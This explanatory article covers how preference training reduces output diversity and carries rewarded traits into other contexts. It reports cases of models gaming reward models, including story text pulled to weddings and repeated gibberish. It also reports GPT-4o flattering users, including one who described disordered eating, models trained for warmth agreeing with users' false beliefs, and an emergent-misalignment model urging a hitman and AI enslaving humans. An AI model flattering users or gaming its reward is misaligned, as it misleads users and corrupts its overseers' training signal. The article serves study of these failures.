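# How preference training narrows what language models say and carries rewarded traits into the wrong contexts

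## What is preference training, and how is variety in a model's output measured?

Preference training is a stage in making AI assistants. Developers collect judgements about which of two or more answers is better, then adjust a language model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers have documented two side effects. A trait that raters liked in one setting, such as a playful tone, can appear in settings where nobody wanted it. The model's answers can also become more alike in wording, style or the opinions they express. Studying these effects requires knowing what each step of training does and how to measure the similarity between answers.

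### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training on a very large body of text raises the probability of the tokens that actually follow. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and a fair amount about the world, but it responds to a question by continuing the text, possibly with three more questions. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch, because the model was trained to capture the statistics of text while the user wants to get something done.

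Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first fix. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to sample prompts without having to specify what makes them good. The base model then trains to imitate those answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

Imitation needs somebody to write the answers, though, and for hard tasks that is slow. Comparing two answers takes less effort, and it works even where no one can state the criterion. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of humour, which is hard to define and fairly easy to recognise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score, so that its scores predict the picks. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between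 two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, annotators are expected to prefer it about 73 times in 100. If it scores two points higher, they are expected to prefer it about 88 times in 100. A score of 3 has no meaning on its own, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores.

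Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, followed this recipe on a small scale. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model with seven billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons in which hired annotators had chosen the better of two summaries. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Kirk and colleagues name ChatGPT and Claude among the products trained with RLHF.

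Researchers can also use a reward model without training the language model any further. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N answers (16 in that study) and the reward model picks the one to keep. This takes a lot of compute to run, but it is a useful control because it separates the effect of selecting answers with a reward model from the effect of training against one.

### The RLHF objective

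Reinforcement learning in RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's own answers. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures that distance. It is the average, over the new model's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference. β sets the weight of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation.

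Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a hundred tries and the new model gives it every second try. The natural logarithm of that fifty-fold increase is about 3.9, so at β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the penalty for that answer is about 0.2 points of reward. If the reward keeps the scale on which the developers fitted it, a lead of 0.2 points corresponds to annotators preferring an answer 55 times in 100, so even a weak preference can offset the penalty for a very large shift in behaviour.

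The penalty keeps the model close to the starting model because the reward model is imprecise and was fitted to a limited set of answers. It can give high scores to text that is very different from those answers and that no annotator would like, and training for high scores will lead the model to produce such text. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after it has stopped tracking what people wanted.

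Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, so the reward can be written in terms of the model's own probabilities. Developers can then train on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The reference model and β play the same roles as before.

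Many recent pipelines add a further round of reinforcement learning that involves no preferences. Its reward is verifiable, meaning that it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. In its "Think" line, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, DPO used about 200,000 preference pairs, and the final stage used about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Any of these stages could change how varied the answers are, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant is not enough alone to identify the effect of preference training.

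### Three things that go by the name of generalisation

Generalisation ordinarily means doing a task well on inputs unlike those in training, which developers want. Kirk and colleagues tested for it by giving news articles to models trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the quality of the RLHF and SFT models' output fell by about the same amount. In a separate test of instruction-following, where the new prompts had several steps that built on one another, the RLHF model held up much better than the SFT model.

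Spread is the unwanted appearance of a trait in contexts where raters never meant to reward it, after they rewarded it in others. For example, annotators might prefer jokey answers when users chat about films. The reward model must also score a joke in an answer about a bereavement, and if no comparison in its data covered such a case, the score may well be high. Chaudhari and colleagues use the term misgeneralisation for the general fault, in which a reward model trained on little feedback gives inaccurate scores to inputs that were not in its training data. They are writing about reward errors in general, not tone, and a wrong score is only one way in which a trait could spread.

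Across-input mode collapse means that a model's answers sound alike whatever the prompt. It is easy to confuse with spread, in which a trait appears in contexts where it does not belong. The two can occur together, but neither implies the other. A model that puts an original joke into every answer, even a message of condolence, shows spread but loses little variety. A model that answers everything in the same inoffensive style, with the same opening and the same closing offer of help, has collapsed across inputs even if no single answer is out of place. Testing for spread means looking for a particular trait where it does not belong, while collapse can be detected by comparing answers to different prompts, without deciding beforehand which feature they will share.

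Success on new inputs is no evidence against either problem. Kirk and colleagues found good generalisation and reduced variety in the same models.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Let D be any formula that takes a set of texts and returns a number for how varied they are. Take N prompts and sample K answers to each, so that Oᵢ is the set of answers to prompt i and oᵢ₁ is the first of them. Kirk and colleagues, with 500 prompts and 16 answers to each, define

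$$\text{per-input diversity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(O_i),\qquad \text{across-input diversity}=D\big(\{o_{11},o_{21},\dots,o_{N1}\}\big)$$

Per-input diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Across-input diversity is how much its answers differ from one prompt to another, taking one answer per prompt. A model that had a fixed, well-fitting answer to each question would have no per-input diversity but could have high across-input diversity. The reverse can also happen. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out that varied replies to each prompt do not guarantee varied replies over a whole test set.

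### Four ways to put a number on it

The remaining choice is D. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) distinguishes diversity of form (different words) from diversity of content (different things said). Most problems with these measures come from confusing the two.

**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The plain distinct score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers, N, by the total number, C. It has a known defect. The longer people or models talk, the more they repeat common words, so the score falls with length even when the habits behind the text stay the same; psycholinguists ran into this with children's speech long ago. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of different tokens one would expect from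 C random draws out of a vocabulary of V:

$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

A single draw misses a given word with probability (V−1)/V, so C draws all miss it with probability ((V−1)/V)^C. The bracket is the chance that the word appears at least once. The name stands for expectation-adjusted distinct, and researchers usually average the score over n-grams of one to five tokens. In the study, two dialogue systems tied at 2.35 on the plain score, though one gave longer replies. The adjusted score ranked that system higher, as did human raters.

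**Embedding distance (SBERT).** A sentence-embedding model such as Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers, so a score of 0 means that all the vectors point in the same direction.

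**Contradiction and entailment (NLI).** Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run an NLI classifier on every ordered pair of answers and sum the scores, counting each contradiction as +1, each neutral pair as 0 and each entailment as −1. Karouzos and colleagues use an averaged version in which 0 means every answer entails every other, 1 means the answers are neutral on balance, and values above 1 mean contradictions outweigh entailments.

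**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow from ecology, where the diversity of a forest is the effective number of species in it. One fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair of answers (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated), divides it by n and computes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and they add up to 1, so one can treat them as shares and take their entropy:

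$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

If all the answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the Vendi score is 1. If all are unrelated, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Uneven sets fall in between, so ninety copies of one answer and ten of an unrelated one score about 1.4. The score is useful because it can be read as an effective number of answers. When a model goes from two equally common, unrelated answers to four and then to eight, the score doubles each time, while the average distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, approaching its maximum of 1.

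### A worked example

Someone asks a model, "Should the town close its high street to cars?" and gets four answers:

- Yes, walking there would be safer.
- Absolutely, since pedestrians face less danger without traffic.
- I'd ban vehicles so nobody on foot gets hurt.
- Definitely: fewer accidents happen when drivers stay away.

These answers contain 31 words, all different. By that measure the set is as varied as possible, yet every answer gives the same opinion for the same reason. Replacing the last answer with "No, shopping there would be harder" adds a second opinion but makes the vocabulary less varied. The set now has 26 different words out of 29, because the new answer repeats "there would be".

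For the other measures, the results below assume that the embedding model gives any two favourable answers a similarity of 0.9, and the objection a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. They also assume that the NLI classifier treats the favourable answers as entailing one another and the objection as contradicting all three.

| Measure | Four in favour | Three in favour, one against |
|---|---|---|
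| EAD (single words) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| NLI, summed over 12 ordered pairs | −12 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 1.42 | 1.95 |

The word-based score moves in the wrong direction, while the other three rise. The Vendi score can be read as the number of distinct answers, which increases from a little over one before the change to about two after it.

Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On a story-writing task, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

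Tevet and Berant tested how well the measures detect differences in content, using sets of replies written by crowdworkers. The wording varied in every set, but the content varied in only some. Stasaski and Hearst report that on the dialogue sets, the distinct score had a rank correlation of 0.34 with whether the writers had been told to vary the content. The correlation was 0.59 for embedding distance, 0.62 for an NLI score weighted by the classifier's confidence, and 0.63 for human judges. The last three are too close to rank. A fall in EAD is therefore decent evidence that wording has become less varied, but weak evidence that ideas have.

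The better measures also have limits. In the averaged NLI version, the set with one objection scores exactly 1, the same as four unrelated remarks, and a high score can come from either a range of views or a model that contradicts itself. Researchers often compute the Vendi score from the same embeddings as the average distance. Karouzos and colleagues do this, and they rightly warn that the two measures should be expected to agree, so their agreement doesn't confirm a result.

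None of the four metrics measures quality either, so a base model can score higher by drifting off topic. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) concludes that diversity should always be assessed alongside quality, because randomly chosen sentences can appear highly diverse.

### Length and temperature

Two further things can produce a difference between models where there is none, or hide one that exists.

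Length complicates these measurements because RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Liu and colleagues themselves found that EAD still declined on Twitter data as texts got longer, so *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in describing it as independent of length. The NLI classifiers were trained on single sentences, so Kirk and colleagues give them sampled sentences instead of whole answers. Even so, they saw no meaningful differences when they tried their measures on instruction-following models, whose outputs are much longer. They think this more likely reflects a weakness in the measures than a real lack of difference between the models. Karouzos and colleagues found that output length did not predict embedding distance across their 15 tasks. For example, answers to school mathematics problems and to a set of trick questions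 both averaged about 140 words, but their diversity was 0.13 and 0.26 respectively. This offers some reassurance, but a comparison between tasks does not rule out a length effect between two models on the same task.

Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns. At 0.6, an 80 to 20 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 91 to 9. Lower temperatures therefore make any model's output look more uniform, though Tevet and Berant found that temperature mostly affects form rather than content. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6 and, as a check, also ran the base model at its recommended settings, with temperature 1. The lower-temperature setting lowered EAD by 18 per cent, embedding distance by 11 per cent and the NLI score by 3 per cent. Kirk and colleagues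 sampled at 1, so their scores cannot safely be compared with those from Olmo 3, only with others from the same study.

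## Where have rewarded traits turned up in the wrong contexts?

In the best-known cases of a rewarded trait turning up in the wrong context, people noticed the trait because it was odd. One OpenAI model steered every story towards a wedding. An update to ChatGPT flattered users who needed caution or disagreement. Later OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins. The evidence is thin for the weddings but fairly good for the goblins.

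### Stories that ended in weddings

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) retells a story heard from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, about his time at OpenAI. Researchers there accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave the model, its story ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually got there plausibly, but in at least one case the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

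Christiano attributes this to a weak sentiment predictor that was probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A continuation with a wedding therefore got the highest score however the story began. He contrasts this with a model trained to do what the user asks, whose best answer depends on the prompt.

Janus suggested that the section break might be an instance of power-seeking, because a fresh start frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. Christiano's explanation accounts for the break well enough. If a wedding scores highest and the current plot offers no quick way to reach one, starting a new story scores better than finishing the old one. One observed case cannot show which explanation is right.

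This is weak evidence. The account is second-hand and includes no sample texts, counts or training settings. Christiano said that the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so "whatever the prompt" refers only to fictional openings. As far as he knew, OpenAI did not look into it further. He has since discussed the retelling in public without disputing it, so something of the kind probably happened.

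The case also fits the definition of spread imperfectly. The researchers rewarded positive sentiment on every prompt, so a cheerful turn in a sad story was part of what they had asked for. The unintended result was that the same event appeared every time, which makes this mainly a case of across-input mode collapse caused by over-optimisation.

A published OpenAI experiment that Christiano worked on is similar to this one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to a collection of books and had it continue short excerpts by 24 tokens. In one version, the reward came from a small classifier that the team had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. In another, hired labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations, and the team trained a reward model on 5,000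 of these choices.

Without a KL penalty, the classifier version collapsed. It produced the same string of words, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly", for excerpts about a dress, an exploded aircraft and a woman's love for a man. The classifier gave such output a 99.97 per cent chance of being positive. With an added bonus for less predictable output, the model still produced gibberish.

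With the penalty, the text stayed readable and became happier. For the version with human labellers, the team adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 10, so a typical continuation became roughly 22,000 times more probable than before. Labellers preferred the result to the original model's text 88 per cent of the time. The paper prints three continuations from each model for each of three excerpts. Somebody smiles in seven of the trained model's nine continuations and in none of the original model's nine. In one excerpt, three characters worried about frightening men walk up to the counter of a police station, and in all three of the trained model's continuations the constable greets them with a smile. Nine short passages are a tiny sample, but they suggest how training a model to write happier text can give it a habit of mentioning one sign of happiness, such as smiling.

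This is probably not the source of the wedding story. None of the printed sentiment samples features a wedding. Twenty-four tokens leave little room to abandon one story and start another, and the model without a penalty wrote gibberish rather than coherent scenes. A longer run, or one with a weaker penalty, might have produced the weddings, but that is a guess.

Ziegler and colleagues report a first-hand accident that resembles the wedding case, but with the reward reversed. A coding error flipped the reward's sign, so training pushed the model towards whatever labellers would rate lowest, while the error's effect on the KL penalty happened to keep the text natural. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished.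 The accident shows that a reward can draw fluent text towards one theme from any starting point, which is the part of Christiano's story that might otherwise seem hard to believe.

Over-optimisation can damage the prose. Janus also reproduces summaries from a later OpenAI model that researchers had over-optimised against a reward for summary quality. The summaries follow one template and share misspellings such as "postponees".

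### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval a larger role as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

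The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can include exploiting quirks in how people judge answers instead of improving the answers. Besides compliments, the model gave answers that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which a user feigning an eating disorder wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations that celebrated them. ChatGPT's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

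OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as a much deeper account, comparable to a good report on a service outage.

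In the second account, OpenAI describes a combination of changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

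This can happen even if none of the signals is faulty. OpenAI does not give the real numbers, but suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 1.5 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal carries 80 per cent of the weight and thumbs carry 20, the frank answer leads by 0.5 points. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points, and training makes flattering answers more common.

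Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for deployment measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

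The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also gone into the new reward. If people reward agreement in training, they'll probably reward it again in a trial. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of this in 2019, after labellers chose their model's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons. The model had copied most of its sentences from the posts, and the team suspected that labellers were looking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. More ratings from the same labellers would not have exposed that habit.

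A reward for approval plausibly contributed to the flattery, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own training, but how much each change in the update contributed is unknown. The timing ties the flattery to the update, but the rollback removed every change at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI reports no comparison with a version trained without that data, and no figures for how much more often the model flattered people or in which kinds of conversation.

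It is also unclear how much of this behavior spread from one context to another. Agreement may have earned approval in harmless conversations and then carried over to dangerous ones. Or users may have pressed thumbs-up for agreement in the dangerous conversations too, in which case the reward was wrong there from the start. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Under either explanation, one default manner had to serve users with very different needs.

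OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to let personality problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches. In its first account, it said that users would be able to choose among several default personalities.

### Goblins

The best-documented case of a rewarded trait spreading began with Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's personalities. Its system prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who would undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage that style, and applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how metaphors about creatures then appeared across ChatGPT.

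The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words were not common enough to cause alarm.

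Mentions of goblins became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". A second investigation at OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet fashion as the cause, because a fashion should have shown up more evenly.

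That concentration alone does not show that the reward was responsible, because a model instructed to be playful might mention goblins without any special training. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out, scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

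Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks invite both goblins and high scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than goblins themselves. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. In the remaining 23.8 per cent of datasets, the creature words brought no advantage or a disadvantage.

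During training, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If training had confined the habit to the personality that earned the reward, the rate without the prompt should have stayed flat. Creature words could still be rare in ordinary answers after such a rise. To take made-up figures, mentions could triple from 40 to 120 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.5 to 1.5 without it.

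OpenAI concludes, in fairly careful terms, that the evidence suggests transfer from Nerdy training. A parallel rise could have another cause, for example something else in the training mix that favoured the same words. A cleaner test would train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and count its goblins. OpenAI does not report one. General explanations of why such transfer happens, and controlled experiments on it, are a separate matter, but the company does propose a feedback loop that could have made this case worse:

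1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers reuse some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on the examples produces the word still more readily.

The loop can carry a habit from one model to the next. An answer written under the Nerdy prompt may end up in a general collection of good answers, and a model trained to imitate that collection learns to mention goblins too. OpenAI has evidence for several of the steps. The audit supports the link between the reward and the words, the training records show the words becoming more common, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing them. OpenAI did not measure how much those examples added to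 the habit, so their effect on the model is an inference.

GPT-5.5 makes the inference more plausible. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. Its training had started before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

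The search also revealed other creatures. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblins and gremlins became less frequent in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This drop is little evidence that the model itself changed, because Nerdy had accounted for two-thirds of goblin mentions, and withdrawing it would remove most of them even if the other personalities behaved as before. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes address the cause, but OpenAI had not yet published results from a model trained with them.

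It was too late to fix this in GPT-5.5's training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and any other animals or creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. This suppresses the habit in the output but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

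A filter or instruction like this depends on someone knowing which word to look for. "Goblin" is easy to spot in advice about an oven. If a reward made answers slightly more confident or more inclined to agree, there would be no such word to spot, and the safety researcher who happened to notice the goblins might have missed the change.

The account is OpenAI's report on its own product, and outsiders cannot check the central figures, which Engadget and The Decoder repeat from OpenAI. Outsiders could see the goblins in their own conversations and the Codex instruction, which Wired had reported the day before OpenAI published its explanation. These confirm the habit but not its cause. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal designed to encourage the personality. That signal could have come from human comparisons or from another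 model applying written criteria.

### Reports from other laboratories

No other laboratory appears to have published a comparable investigation since. The nearest candidate involves Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to the newsletter *Through the Relational Lens #6*, users reported that Claude kept interrupting long conversations to suggest that they go to bed, drink water or take a break, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Anthropic staff reportedly called this "a bit of a character tic", and the newsletter attributes it to training that emphasised users' well-being. That would make it similar to the goblin case, since a suggestion that is kind late at night also appeared in the morning. But the newsletter doesn't count the incidents or examine the rewards, so its explanation is unverified.

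Mother Jones compares the goblins with an episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. In both cases, users saw an irrelevant subject keep coming back. However, xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on an unauthorised modification by an employee. If that is right, the behaviour did not require a rewarded trait to spread, and users could not have identified the kind of fault from the repetition alone.

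## Why does a rewarded trait spread, and can it be confined?

OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without that prompt. Such spread has four main explanations. They can all be true at once, and more than one probably applied to the goblins, but each suggests a different remedy.

### Four explanations

**The reward measures a trait that usually accompanies the quality developers want.** *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken instead of signs of the disease. Similarly, if the better answers in a reward model's data were also more cheerful, the model may score cheerfulness instead of quality. The wedding stories fit this explanation. Developers can test it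 by scoring answers with and without the trait in contexts where people would dislike the trait. If answers with the trait still score well there, the reward is at fault.

**The training data cover only one context.** The reward may be right wherever developers applied it, but if every playful example comes with a request for playfulness, a model that is always playful fits the data as well as one that is playful only on request. Højmark and colleagues also mention a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. If this is why a trait spreads, examples from other contexts should confine it, even if the original reward stays the same.

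**A model uses the same weights for every prompt and personality.** Training that makes playful words more likely after one prompt therefore changes weights that the model uses for all the others. If this is why the trait spreads, researchers should find similar internal changes on prompts inside and outside the training context, and reversing those changes should reduce the trait in both.

**The model's outputs are reused as training data.** OpenAI proposed this feedback loop to explain the goblins. If the loop is spreading the trait, the trait should grow with each round of training, and filtering the reused outputs should stop the growth.

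A small calculation shows how one-context data and shared weights work together. Suppose training changes the log-odds that an answer shows the trait by

$$\Delta=a+b\,c$$

Suppose the strength of a trait is a + bc, where a is a general tendency, b is a tendency tied to the context, and c is how strongly the network registers that context. Let c equal c₀ in the rewarded context and 0 everywhere else. If all the training happens in the rewarded context, each step of gradient descent changes b by c₀ times as much as it changes a. The share of the change that also appears elsewhere is therefore 1/(1+c₀²), which is half when c₀ = 1 and 92 per cent when c₀ = 0.3. Adding examples from other contexts, where the trait should stay as rare as before, keeps a near zero, so the change has to come from b.

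Real networks have billions of weights, so these percentages are only illustrations, but the formula helps interpret OpenAI's records. When a word is rare, a given rise in log-odds multiplies its frequency by about the same factor, whatever the starting frequency. Creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is what the formula gives when almost all of the change is general. The prompt was long and distinctive, so the model had plenty of information to distinguish the two conditions.

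### Warmth and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether training a model to be warmer also changes the accuracy of its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b, with eight billion parameters, to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

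The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The average increase ran from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. It also depended on what the researchers added to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any statement of emotion | 8.9 |
| A statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
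| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and a statement of emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average effect on plain questions.

The team checked several other possible causes. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on one. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make models less accurate.

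In this experiment, the models trained to be warm also agreed more often with users who were wrong. The trait spread to a related behaviour rather than to new contexts, because the training conversations already included factual, technical, creative and advice questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation tend to occur together in human writing, so training on one may strengthen the other.

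The rewriting instructions make this less surprising. The version printed in the preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, required GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to reassure the user and validate their feelings. Validating a sad person's feelings is close to validating the false claim in the same message. Repeating the experiment with friendly wording but no validation would show how much of the effect comes from tone alone.

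The experiment trained the models to imitate rewritten replies, and no annotator or reward model chose between answers. A faulty reward in the warmth training therefore cannot explain the errors. But the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be under RLHF or DPO, and it does not rule out that earlier preference training contributed. All five models were already assistants before the warmth training, and Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that human raters reward warmth over correctness. The warmth training could have strengthened an association the models had learned from such ratings.

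The team also asked for warmth in a system prompt, without further training. Accuracy fell again, though less than after warmth training and not consistently. When the question included a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. So the association between warmth and agreement was partly present before the warmth training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

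Traits spread in a much stranger way in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, such as advice to hire a hitman or claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent.

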